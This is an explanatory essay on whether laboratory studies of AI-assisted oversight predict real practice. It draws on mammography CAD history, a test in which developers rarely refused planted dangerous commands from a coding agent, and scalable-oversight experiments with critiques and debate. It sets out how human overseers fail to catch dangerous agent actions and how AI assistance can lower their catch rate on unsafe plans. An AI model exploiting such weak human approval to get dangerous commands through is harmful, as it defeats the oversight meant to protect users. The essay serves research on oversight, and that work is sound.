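# Do Laboratory Studies of AI-Assisted Human Oversight Predict Oversight Quality in Practice?

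## What reader studies and oversight experiments measure

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person checks what an AI system has produced or proposes to do, and can stop or correct it. For example, a radiologist might review a program's marks on a mammogram, or a programmer might read a command before it runs. AI systems now do work that their overseers struggle to follow unaided, so researchers build AI tools to help with the checking and test them in short controlled experiments. The results may not hold in ordinary work. In breast screening, health authorities approved and paid for computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, because early evidence was promising, but large studies of ordinary practice then found no benefit.

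### A developer and a permission prompt

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software for a developer. Under the default settings described in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), it prompts the developer to approve or reject every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) before carrying it out. Nearly all of these commands are harmless. The prompts exist so that the developer will notice the occasional command that would delete a database or publish a secret.

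Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the longer plans that the agent presents. The 97% figure alone is weak evidence about whether users notice dangerous commands. If 3% of commands were dangerous, users who rejected all of those and approved the rest would also have a 97% approval rate.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what, and they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands and now replaces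 manual approval by default on several subscription plans.

This comparison tests a person alone against a machine alone, so it does not measure how well a person would do with the machine's help, such as seeing the automated verdict beside the prompt. The published counts allow a rough estimate. The automated check let through 116 dangerous commands, 6 of which the testers had refused, so a rule that let either party block a command would have stopped 943 instead of 937. But that assumes the testers would behave the same way if they saw the verdict. They might look harder at flagged commands or stop checking the rest. Finding out requires an experiment in which people check commands both with and without the aid.

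### How a reader study works

Medicine has a standard form of that experiment, called a reader study. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a study in which readers, such as radiologists, interpret images for a specified clinical task and give an objective answer, such as a rating of how likely a disease is. The paper contrasts this with a questionnaire about whether clinicians like the software. A study of an AI aid typically has two arms, one in which people read the images alone and one in which they use the aid.

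Investigators first choose the cases. Taking consecutive patients from a range of hospitals keeps the mix realistic, but when a disease is rare, investigators need a very large number of patients to find enough who have it. Many studies therefore use an enriched set, in which the disease is much more common than in practice. In *Evaluation of the Applicability of an Overseas-Trained Artificial Intelligence System* (2026), readers judged 40 mammography examinations, 21 of which showed cancer.

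Each case then needs a reference standard, an established true answer that may rest on a biopsy, later examinations or expert judgment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices before they go on sale, gives detailed advice on setting this standard in *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a nonbinding guide for makers of detection software. The FDA recommends that the experts who set the standard not also serve as readers.

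In a fully crossed study, every reader judges every case both with and without the aid, so each reader serves as their own comparison. In a sequential design, the reader gives an unaided judgment, then immediately sees the aid's marks and may revise that judgment. In a crossover design, readers see half the cases with the aid and half without, then swap the halves in a later session. The FDA recommends a gap of at least four weeks between sessions so that readers forget the images. Sequential readers spend extra time on each case, which may help them even if the aid doesn't, and they may hold back on the unaided judgment because they know they can revise it. A crossover avoids these problems but adds variation between sessions.

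Last, the investigators score the judgments against the truth and compare the two arms. Their statistics must account for variation among both readers and cases if the conclusion is to apply beyond the radiologists who took part.

This procedure can also be used outside medicine. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people worked with and without an AI assistant to review court cases in which the defendant had not responded. Assisted reviewers were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and finished 24% to 34% faster.

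### Sensitivity, specificity and the ROC curve

"More accurate" can mean several things, and the differences matter most when people are looking for something rare. In a hypothetical example, a coding agent proposes 1,000 commands and a reviewer checks them all.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocks | 12 | 49 | 61 |
| Reviewer approves | 8 | 931 | 939 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

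In this example, a reviewer checks 1,000 cases, 20 of which contain the target. The reviewer catches 12 of the 20 targets and correctly passes 931 of the 980 clean cases. Prevalence, the share of cases that contain the target, is 2%. Sensitivity, the share of targets that the reviewer catches, is 60%. Specificity, the share of clean cases that the reviewer correctly passes, is 95%. Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 94.3%, which is lower than the 98% a reviewer would score by approving everything.

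Sensitivity alone can also mislead. The 13.6% in Anthropic's test is a sensitivity, and the planted commands can't be used to measure specificity because all of them were dangerous. A tester who refused every prompt would have scored 100% without completing any work.

Now suppose the reviewer becomes more suspicious and blocks 16 of the dangerous commands and 196 of the safe ones. Sensitivity rises to 80% and specificity falls to 80%. The reviewer has not necessarily become better at telling dangerous commands from safe ones, because lowering the threshold for blocking would produce the same change without any gain in skill.

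The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve separates a reviewer's skill from their threshold by plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) at every threshold the reviewer might adopt. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 for perfect discrimination and 0.5 for guessing. It equals the chance that the reviewer finds a randomly chosen dangerous command more suspicious than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. Joining our reviewer's two operating points to the corners of the plot with straight lines gives an area of 0.84. To draw the full curve, investigators ask readers for graded ratings instead of yes-or-no answers.

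The FDA recommends an ROC measure for the main analysis, with sensitivity and specificity reported alongside. Both kinds of measure are useful because the AUC describes how well someone can rank cases, while sensitivity and specificity describe how well they make yes-or-no decisions, such as a developer's decision whether to approve a command.

The rest of the discussion depends on the assistance effect, which is accuracy with the aid minus accuracy without it, measured under stated conditions. "Accuracy" here can mean sensitivity, specificity, AUC or the share of correct answers, and the choice can determine whether an aid appears to help.

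In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), committees of human raters answered 62.5% of questions correctly without assistance, 61.7% with one form of AI assistance and 64.5% with another. Accuracy rose on questions that the AI model under review had got right, but on questions it had got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with one form and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the other. Accuracy also rose on safe plans for AI agents but fell on detailed, unsafe plans, from 89.7% to 81.2% and 84.9% with the two forms of assistance. The overall averages don't show that assisted committees caught fewer unsafe plans, even though catching them is an overseer's job. These comparisons are observational, so the assistance may not have caused the differences.

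### Judging an AI's work and working with an AI

Two kinds of AI experiment borrow from reader studies. One kind tests scalable oversight methods, which are meant to let a person or a weaker model judge the work of a more capable AI system. In these experiments, the cases are AI outputs, the target is an error in them, and the reader is usually called the judge. The aid is the method being tested, such as a debate between two AI systems.

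When the AI is more capable than the judge, it is unclear who can supply the right answers to use as a reference standard. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) uses an approach called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose tasks on which the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts in the field. The participants try to get reliable answers with the model's help but without access to expert knowledge, which the researchers then use to score the answers.

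*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines human uplift studies as those that measure how access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. Most are randomized controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets access. Researchers have run them on biological threats, software development and legal services, among other subjects. Paskov and colleagues concede that the name is a misnomer, since some of these studies find no uplift.

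A scalable oversight experiment measures whether a person judges an AI's work correctly, while a human uplift study measures whether access to an AI makes a person better at a task.

Uplift can be large even when participants do no oversight. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people two-choice questions on which the AI model was right 75% of the time. A participant who knew nothing about the subject would score 50% by guessing and 75% by copying every answer from the model, an uplift of 25 percentage points without catching any of the model's errors.

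Real participants are less extreme, but the concern still applies. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data from the sandwiching experiment, they found signs that participants answered factual questions themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. With this strategy, a person and a model together can outperform either one alone, even if the person cannot tell the model's good answers from its bad ones.

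### What it takes for a result to carry over

The question is whether the effect of AI assistance measured in a laboratory study predicts its effect in ordinary practice, which has its own cases, people and pressures.

Laboratories are unrealistic in many ways, and it is tempting to list them and conclude that the results are worthless. That would be too quick. The assistance effect is a difference between two arms, so a flaw that shifts both arms equally drops out:

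laboratory effect = practice effect + (shift in the aided arm − shift in the unaided arm)

Radiologists in a reader study often see the images without the patient's history. If this lowers their sensitivity by five points whether or not they have the aid, their scores are too low in both arms, but the difference between the arms is still correct. Petrick and colleagues defend enriched laboratory designs on similar grounds, saying that the designs are meant to measure the contribution of the aid, not clinicians' "absolute" performance in the real world.

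The defence fails when the shifts are unequal. The FDA points out that a study will overstate the benefit of an aid if investigators fill the test set with difficult cases and the aid helps most with those cases. Readers' starting performance also matters, because a reader who already catches 97% of targets can't gain the ten percentage points available to one who catches 60%. A flaw that changes where readers start can therefore also change how much an aid can help them. For every artificial feature of an experiment, we have to ask whether it affects people with the aid differently from people without it.

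A laboratory study might be used to make predictions of very different strength: absolute performance (developers with this tool will catch 80% of dangerous commands), the size of the benefit (the tool will raise the catch rate by ten percentage points), or only whether the tool will do more good than harm. A company that relies on human approval as a safeguard needs the absolute figure, because the damage comes from the dangerous commands that reviewers approve. A hospital deciding whether an aid is worth its price needs the size of the benefit. Someone deciding whether to use a free aid only needs to know whether it will do more good than harm.

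All three predictions can fail together. In *Impact of Prevalence and Case Distribution in Lab-based Diagnostic Imaging Studies*, Gallas, Chen and colleagues (2019) checked laboratory studies against a trial of 49,528 women that had compared digital mammography with film. Among women with dense breasts, the trial had found that the AUC was 0.11 higher for digital mammography than for film. The researchers ran five reader studies on images from the trial, with twenty radiologists in each.

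Absolute performance differed greatly between the trial and the laboratory. Radiologists reading digital images had a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 91% in the trial, compared with 68% and 61% in the laboratory study with the fewest cancers. The benefit of digital also disappeared. All five differences in AUC slightly favoured film, by 0.005 to 0.047, and none met the researchers' standard for statistical significance.

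Enrichment does not seem to explain the conflict. Cancer was far more common among the laboratory cases (10.6% to 45.6%) than among the women with dense breasts in the trial (0.8%), but the difference in AUC between digital and film stayed much the same across the five studies as prevalence rose. Gallas and colleagues attribute the conflict to differences in statistical analysis and image processing. The trial's original processing software was no longer available, and the laboratory's monitors were not calibrated. Because readers saw the original films, these problems affected only the digital images and did not cancel out in the comparison. No AI aid was involved, so we cannot use this case to estimate how often studies of AI assistance go wrong in this way.

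Researchers sort such failures by the kind of validity they threaten, and Paskov and colleagues use three kinds for uplift studies. Construct validity is the extent to which what a study manipulates and measures matches what it was meant to study. Internal validity is the extent to which the study meets the conditions for a causal conclusion about its own participants, for instance that the aid, rather than extra reading time, raised their scores. External validity is the extent to which a sound causal result holds for other people, settings and outcomes. The mammography studies suggest that moving from laboratory to practice can raise problems of construct validity as well as external validity, because "digital mammography" with substitute software on uncalibrated monitors was arguably not the technology that the trial had tested.

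## Computer-aided detection in mammography: early promise and later results

Computer-aided detection (CAD) entered American breast screening in 1998, when the FDA approved the M1000 ImageChecker. The machine scanned a film mammogram with a laser, searched the digital image for possible signs of cancer, and displayed the image on a monitor with markers over the suspicious areas. According to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record, the radiologist was to read the films first and then look at the marks to check for anything missed.

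The FDA (1998) estimated that for every 80 cancers radiologists found through routine screening, they missed another 20, about half of them because they overlooked visible features. The agency announced that the ImageChecker had improved radiologists' detection rate from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88, a gain in sensitivity of about eight percentage points. The announcement reads as if radiologists had been observed finding the extra cancers.

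### What the approval evidence measured

The manufacturer, R2 Technology, ran the studies behind the approval, which covered more than 40,000 mammograms. But later descriptions suggest that much of the early evidence concerned the software rather than the people using it. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) describes the early supporting studies as laboratory work that measured how well CAD programs marked cancers on selected mammograms. An FDA medical officer also described the software's performance when the agency's outside advisers met in 1998 and unanimously endorsed the device. The officer said that the ImageChecker could "identify and mark for further review" 31% to 44% more potentially positive mammograms, according to The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By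 Radiology Panel*.

The figure of 88 in 100 may have been a projection. If ten of the 20 missed cancers were oversights, the software marked eight of those ten, and radiologists acted on all eight marks, the number detected would rise from 80 to 88. This is a guess, because the FDA's announcement does not show its calculation, but the manufacturer's later claims do have this form. beudamed's *P970058 S012* reproduces a change to the product's label that the FDA approved in February 2002. The claim on the old label was that for every 100,000 cancers found by screening, the ImageChecker "could result in" early detection of another 30,500. The claim on the new label was earlier detection of "up to 23.4%" of cancers, among women who had had a mammogram 9 to 24 months before.

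More information is available for MammoReader, a rival system that the FDA approved in January 2002. The FDA's summary, which appears in Innolitics' *SECOND LOOK*, describes two studies.

To estimate the benefit, investigators collected 327 cancers for which they could find an earlier mammogram that a radiologist had passed as clear. Three radiologists looked at each pair of examinations, knowing from the reports where the cancer had turned up. They judged whether it was already visible on the earlier films and whether it would have justified calling the woman back if something had drawn attention to it. After weighting each case by the share of radiologists who said yes, the investigators counted 109 such cancers. MammoReader had marked 75 of them, or 23% of the 327.

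To estimate how many extra tests the system would lead to, ten radiologists read ordinary screening examinations, making 1,500 readings with the system and 1,500 without it. Their recall rate, the share of women they would call back for more tests, rose from 15.1% without the system to 18.1% with it.

Radiologists used MammoReader in the study of its drawbacks but not in the study of its benefit. The 23% benefit assumes that radiologists would pick out the true mark every time, although the software put an average of 3.3 false marks on each examination without cancer. It is therefore closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of how much the software helps them.

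It is also hard to infer benefit from marks because MammoReader was best at marking the cancers on which human readers most readily agreed. It marked 39 of the 53 earlier lesions that all three radiologists considered worth a recall (74%), but only 26 of the 56 that one of the three did (46%).

A press release from the Radiological Society of North America, *Computers Significantly Increase Breast Cancer Detection Rate* (2004), also treated cancers marked by software as if radiologists had caught them. It was based on research in which CAD software, run on old mammograms, marked 71% of the cancers that two readers had missed. This was an impressive result for the software, but no radiologist's detection rate had increased.

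### Early studies in working clinics

Some early studies did measure what radiologists caught. The best known, which Freer and Ulissey published in 2001, covered 12,860 women at a community breast centre in Texas. It used a sequential design, in which radiologists judged each mammogram before and after seeing the software's marks. Cancers detected rose by 19.5% and the recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. The share of biopsies that found cancer stayed at 38%, so the extra recalls did not seem to be causing a large increase in unnecessary biopsies. Freer told a radiology meeting that no other new technology had raised the centre's detection rate by 20% at one time, CancerNetwork reported.

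This is much better evidence than a count of marks. The patients were real, cancer was as rare as usual, and a radiologist had to act on the mark for a cancer to count. But the numbers were small. At the usual rate of four or five detected cancers per 1,000 women, a study of this size would contain 50 or 60 cancers, and the gain would be about ten women. Morton, Whaley and colleagues later ran a similar study on 18,096 women, reported in *Screening mammograms*. CAD added 8 cancers to the 105 radiologists had found without it, a gain of 7.6%.

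In a sequential study, busy radiologists may give the films only a cursory look before they check the software's marks, and the software then gets credit for cancers that they would have found anyway. Robert Nishikawa, a CAD researcher at the University of Chicago, raised this problem in a 2011 talk that the radiology news site AuntMinnie (2011) covered. He thought the bias could also run the other way, because radiologists in a study may read with unusual care to avoid published results in which the software outperforms them. It is unclear from the published studies which effect was larger.

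To discourage cursory first readings, Fiona Gilbert's group in Britain withheld the computer's marks in a small fraction of cases. The radiologists knew this would sometimes happen, so they had a reason to look carefully the first time.

### Payment and spread

Even after CAD was approved, radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001, according to Lehman and colleagues. Congress then required Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, to cover CAD, and in 2002 Medicare increased what it paid. By 2008, radiologists were using CAD on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. By 2015, Medicare was paying about $7 an examination for CAD and many private insurers were paying over $20, which cost the country more than $400 million a year.

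When payments for computer-aided detection (CAD) rose, most of the evidence came from studies of the marks the software placed on mammograms and from small studies in which radiologists read each mammogram first without CAD and then with it. Neither kind of study compared clinics that used CAD with clinics that did not.

### What happened in ordinary practice

Joshua Fenton, a physician at the University of California, Davis, led three large comparisons of that sort. The first, published in 2007, used 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states. After seven of the facilities introduced CAD between 1998 and 2002, their specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and their biopsy rate rose by nearly 20%. Their cancer detection rate barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Across all 43 facilities, the area under the ROC curve was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without. MDedge's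 *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy* reported that an accompanying editorial called the results surprising and disappointing.

The 2007 results are strong evidence about false alarms but weak evidence about missed cancers. Sensitivity at the seven facilities rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women with cancer had been screened with CAD, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Fenton's team calculated that a proper test of sensitivity would need around 750,000 mammograms.

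Fenton's 2011 study covered 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres, but only 25 of the centres used CAD. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, CAD had been used for 1,013 women with cancer, and sensitivity did not change. Specificity fell again, but only from 91.9% to 91.4%. The harm looked much smaller than it had in 2007, but there was still no clear benefit.

In 2013 Fenton's team studied Medicare records and found more favourable results. Clinics using CAD diagnosed more ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts, and found invasive cancers at an earlier stage, Health Imaging reported. They also ordered more follow-up tests. It is unclear whether the extra DCIS diagnoses helped patients. Some of the lesions would have become dangerous, but Fenton's team warned that "many DCIS lesions may be overdiagnosed", particularly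 in older women, as quoted in The ASCO Post. Treating an overdiagnosed lesion does not benefit the patient.

Lehman and colleagues set out to address a possible objection to these studies, that they had evaluated CAD too early, on film and with radiologists who were still learning to use it. They used only digital mammograms, 625,625 in total, which 271 radiologists at 66 facilities had read between 2003 and 2009.

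| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 495,818 | 129,807 |
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| DCIS found per 1,000 examinations | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference, so inexperience does not explain the result. The study was also precise enough to make a large benefit unlikely. After adjusting for the women's age, screening history and other factors, Lehman and colleagues estimated an odds ratio for sensitivity of 0.81, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 1.10. (An odds ratio below 1 means that the odds of catching a cancer were lower with CAD.) Even an odds ratio of 1.10 would raise sensitivity only from 87.3% to about 88.3%, a gain of one percentage point, compared with the eight points the FDA had announced.

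Lehman and colleagues also compared the same radiologists' performance with and without CAD. Of the 271 radiologists, 107 had read some examinations each way, often because they worked at more than one site. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without, so they missed about 17% of cancers with CAD and about 10% without. The odds ratio for detecting a cancer with CAD was 0.53 (interval 0.29 to 0.97).

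Comparing each radiologist with themselves removes differences in skill, the obvious concern when some clinics buy a technology and others don't. However, these radiologists read only 45,990 examinations without CAD. At the study's overall rate of five cancers per 1,000 examinations, that is about 230 cancers, of which they would have missed roughly two dozen. A few more misses would have changed the result considerably. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this was a subgroup analysis. It is reasonable to conclude that CAD did not help these radiologists much, but it is less certain that CAD harmed them.

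### Did reader studies overstate the benefit?

At least one good reader study of CAD predicted the disappointing results later seen in practice. The history of CAD is therefore not simply one of exciting laboratory results, obtained on artificial sets of cases, that failed to carry over to practice.

Stephen Taplin and colleagues published a reader study of CAD in 2006, a few months before Fenton's first paper. As Patient Care reported, 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without CAD, in sessions six months apart. The set was heavily enriched with cancer cases. One third of the women had stayed free of cancer for two years, one third had developed cancer within a year of the mammogram, and the rest had developed it in the year after that. Of the cancers that appeared within a year, the radiologists identified 63.2% without CAD and 62% with it.

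The study's absolute figures are far from those in practice, where sensitivity was above 80%. But from its estimate of the effect of assistance, a reader in 2006 could have predicted roughly what Lehman and colleagues found in 2015.

Taplin's data also suggest why the average did not change. According to Lehman and colleagues, radiologists were significantly less likely to call a visible, non-calcified lesion abnormal if CAD had not marked it. If a missing mark reassures people, an aid can lead them to miss some cancers while helping them find others.

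*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, an Italian reader study, had a different result from Taplin's. It also had 19 radiologists, who read 120 cases, including 31 interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds after a radiologist passed the mammogram as clear. With CAD, the radiologists' sensitivity rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, and 17 of the 19 improved. Results like this make people suspicious of reader studies, because the investigators chose cancers that had already got past a radiologist, and those are the cases where a second look can help most.

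The gain is also smaller than it first appears. With CAD, the same radiologists recalled 23.9% of the women without cancer, up from 16.9%. If they had ignored the marks and recalled at random one in twelve of the women they had not already recalled, their false alarms would have risen by the same amount and their sensitivity would have reached about 38%. Random extra recalls would therefore have produced more than half of the apparent gain. The other four points or so may be a real benefit of the software.

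Other reader studies sometimes found a modest benefit from CAD and sometimes none. *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system* (Jung, Kang and colleagues, 2014) found small gains in sensitivity among 20 readers. The largest recent reader study that Lehman and colleagues knew of, which used digital mammograms from a major trial, found that CAD had no effect. It therefore seems wrong to blame reader studies as a class for the early optimism about CAD, since the largest predicted benefits came from studies that counted CAD's marks, and the 20% figure came from a working clinic.

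### The British trial

Unlike American screening programmes, European ones have two radiologists read each mammogram independently, under European guidelines (Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2012, *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*). This doubles the work, so the practical question in Europe was whether CAD could replace the second radiologist.

*CAD boosts single reading of mammograms* (Ridley, 2006) describes a study by Gilbert's group in which eight radiologists reread 10,267 mammograms from a decade earlier. The results favoured CAD, although recalls might rise. The group then ran a randomised trial, published in 2008 as *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*. Two readers together had a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 97.4%. One reader with CAD found about as many cancers, of much the same kind.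 The group concluded that one reader with CAD could be an alternative to two.

This is the best-designed study in the early history of CAD, and its result is favourable. It contradicts the American results less directly than it may seem to, because it compared one reader using CAD with two readers, not with one reader alone. The result shows that CAD helped the single reader only if we assume that two readers in this programme would have caught more cancers than one. That is plausible, since it is the reason for having two, but the trial did not test it. British radiologists also recalled far fewer women than American ones did, as the specificity of 97.4% shows. Readers with a high threshold for recall may gain more from a prompt to look again.

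### Objections to the practice studies

None of the American practice studies was randomised. Facilities chose whether to buy CAD, and some radiologists may have used it mainly on difficult cases. In the data that Lehman and colleagues used, 73% of the women in the CAD group had had a mammogram about a year earlier, compared with 58% of the others. Recent screening has already removed the easier cancers, so the cancers left are harder to find. In Fenton's 2007 data, radiologists caught 77% of cancers in women screened about a year before and 88% in women screened about two years before. Lehman and colleagues adjusted for this difference but could not adjust for unrecorded ones. They also did not assess which CAD software the clinics were using, according to 2 Minute Medicine, a site that summarises medical research.

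Nishikawa's deeper objection was that comparing detection rates before and after a clinic adopts CAD will hide the benefit even if CAD works well. AuntMinnie's account gives an example in which 100 new cancers appear each year and radiologists find any missed cancer at the next annual screening.

| | Cancers present | Found | Missed until next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each year before CAD | 120 | 100 | 20 |
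| First year with CAD | 120 | 110 | 10 |
| Each later year with CAD | 110 | 100 | 10 |

CAD halves the number of cancers the clinic misses, but after the first year the clinic finds the same number as before, because it cannot find more cancers than arise. The benefit is that each year ten fewer women wait another year for their diagnosis. Nishikawa therefore wanted researchers to set aside before-and-after studies and look at the size and stage of tumours. The before-and-after studies showed an average gain in cancers detected of under 2%. Studies in which radiologists read the same women's mammograms without and then with CAD showed a gain of 5.3% by one of Nishikawa's tallies and 9.3% by another.

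Levman (2013), in *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, argues that this objection also applies to sensitivity, even though sensitivity is a share and not a count. Practice studies count a cancer as missed only if it is found within about a year of a clear mammogram. If it stays undetected until the next round of screening, they record the woman as healthy and correctly cleared.

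Levman imagines a centre that finds 800 cancers a year by mammography, while another 200 women are diagnosed with cancer after a clear result. Its measured sensitivity is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. The centre then adopts CAD and finds 100 more cancers, which it would otherwise have found only at a later screening. Measured sensitivity becomes 900 out of 1,100, or 81.8%. The centre finds 12.5% more cancers, but its measured sensitivity rises by only 1.8 points. If it had counted those 100 cancers as misses before adopting CAD, its initial sensitivity would have been 800 out of 1,100, or 72.7%, and the gain would have been nine points.

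These arguments weaken the case that CAD did nothing. Levman's also applies to the later study by Lehman and colleagues, which defined a miss in the same way. The one-point limit calculated above for CAD's benefit is therefore too strict if many of the extra cancers would have stayed hidden for more than a year. The earlier stage at diagnosis in Fenton's 2013 study is also the kind of evidence Nishikawa had asked for two years before.

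However, these arguments explain only how a useful aid could look useless, not how it could look harmful. The area under the ROC curve was lower with CAD in both Fenton's 2007 study and Lehman's, where it fell from 0.88 to 0.84 over the range of false-alarm rates that the radiologists covered. The arguments also don't apply to Taplin's study, in which the same people read the same mammograms twice and the investigators already knew who had developed cancer up to two years later. Levman goes too far in concluding from the flaw in Fenton's method that CAD was "in fact assisting" radiologists, because the flaw could have concealed a benefit but is not evidence of one.

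### Poor studies, a weak tool or careless use

Three different things may have gone wrong with CAD, and they call for different remedies.

Some of the evidence was flawed however good the software was, because a count of marks on missed cancers cannot show that radiologists will act on the marks. This flaw may account for much of the gap between the manufacturers' claims and the later results. It cannot explain the 19.5% gain that Freer and Ulissey reported, because they measured what radiologists caught when they used CAD.

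CAD's useful marks were also hard to pick out from its false ones. In the most optimistic case that Lehman and colleagues consider, CAD raises sensitivity by 20%. A radiologist using it would then find one extra cancer for every 1,000 women, but would have to pick out the one useful mark from among 2,000 to 4,000 false ones. A radiologist who dismissed every mark without looking at it would be right almost every time and would save much effort. The software could therefore mark most cancers and still be of little use, because radiologists need to know which marks to believe. Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008), in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, expected CAD to become more important but accepted that its designers had neglected some important issues.

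Finally, radiologists may not have used CAD as its makers intended. The approval assumed that they would read the films in full before looking at CAD's marks. Nothing in a busy clinic enforces that order, and a radiologist who glances at the films and then relies on the marks is using CAD as a first reader, which was not an approved use. This would fit the lower sensitivity with CAD among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without it. But this is conjecture, because the registries recorded whether radiologists used CAD, not how they used it. Lehman and colleagues allow that training might help.

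Every study of CAD in practice measured the software and the way people used it together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the disappointing results. This hardly mattered to a hospital deciding whether to buy CAD, but it matters a great deal for predicting how a better tool would perform. Fewer false marks would fix the problem with the software but might make the problem with its use worse, by giving radiologists more reason to trust it.

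In February 2020, the FDA moved the ImageChecker into a class of devices whose makers must show that the device "improves reader performance" in the intended patients. A submission like MammoReader's, which did not compare how many cancers readers detected with and without the system, would no longer be enough. The rule specifies that readers use the device according to its instructions, so it leaves open what happens when they don't.

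## How scalable-oversight experiments are built and what they found

The weakest evidence for computer-aided detection came from counting the software's marks and assuming that radiologists would act on them. Early experiments on scalable oversight mostly avoided that mistake by having a person reach a verdict and scoring that verdict. Their main weakness is that many found AI help better than no help, or one kind of help better than another, without showing that the judge did better than someone who simply believed the AI.

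### Questioning a model and reading its criticisms

The simplest design lets a person ask the model anything. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, the first test of sandwiching, gave participants a chat window and two sets of multiple-choice questions. One set came from MMLU, a collection of school and professional exam questions, and participants lacked much of the knowledge they needed to answer them. The other came from QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. The model had the full text, but participants had five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story. On its own, the model got about 40% of the questions wrong in each set.

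Bowman and colleagues compared the participants' assisted answers with the model's answers and with the participants' unaided answers to other questions from the same sets. Participants scored much higher with the model's help than either they or the model did alone. But only ten people took part, and the researchers excluded the best unaided scorer on each set because these two people already outscored the model. The exclusion is defensible because sandwiching requires judges who know less than the model, but the researchers admit that it makes failures of assistance harder to see. The participants also learned the right answer after every question, which an overseer in practice does not. They were also overconfident. On exam questions where their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, they were right 81% of the time.

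A second design gives the judge written criticisms of the AI's work. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to point out flaws in summaries. Paid reviewers read a summary and listed every flaw they could find. Some worked alone, while others saw eight criticisms from the model and could adopt any of them. The researchers hid nothing from the reviewers and set no time limit, but told them to read only as much of the original text as they needed.

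To check whether the extra criticisms were correct, the researchers had people write some summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Reviewers found 27% of these flaws on their own and 45% with the model's help.

These summaries, like Anthropic's planted commands, cannot be used to calculate specificity, but the share of criticisms judged valid is a rough substitute. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 73% of unaided reviewers' criticisms valid, and 71% of aided reviewers'. Valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary with aid, which implies that mistaken ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Some of the gain may therefore come from reviewers making more criticisms of every kind. But criticisms made at random would surely have been valid much less than 71% of the time, so the model seems to have given reviewers real information.

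McAleese and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to computer code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises this line of work as showing that written criticisms help people find flaws in summaries and code that models have written, but that the critics sometimes invent problems.

### One adviser or two

In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it, while in debate, two experts argue for opposing answers. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as an AI safety method in 2018. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so that a judge who couldn't check a claim could still learn from whether the opponent refuted it.

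The first human tests were discouraging. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested judges recruited online on questions about QuALITY stories, each with one right and one wrong answer. Human writers stood in for the AI and wrote an argument for each answer. The judges had 90 seconds with the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw short quotations the writers had picked, and some saw the story, the quotations and the arguments.

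Judges benefited from the quotations but not from the arguments. The researchers split the questions into three groups by how they had chosen the wrong answer. In every group, judges who saw arguments were 1.6 to 4.6 percentage points less accurate than judges who saw only the quotations.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), a follow-up by the same group, tested whether adding counter-arguments would make the arguments useful to judges. It also gave judges up to five minutes for each judgment and kept only the better half of the judges from a trial run, but the arguments still didn't help.

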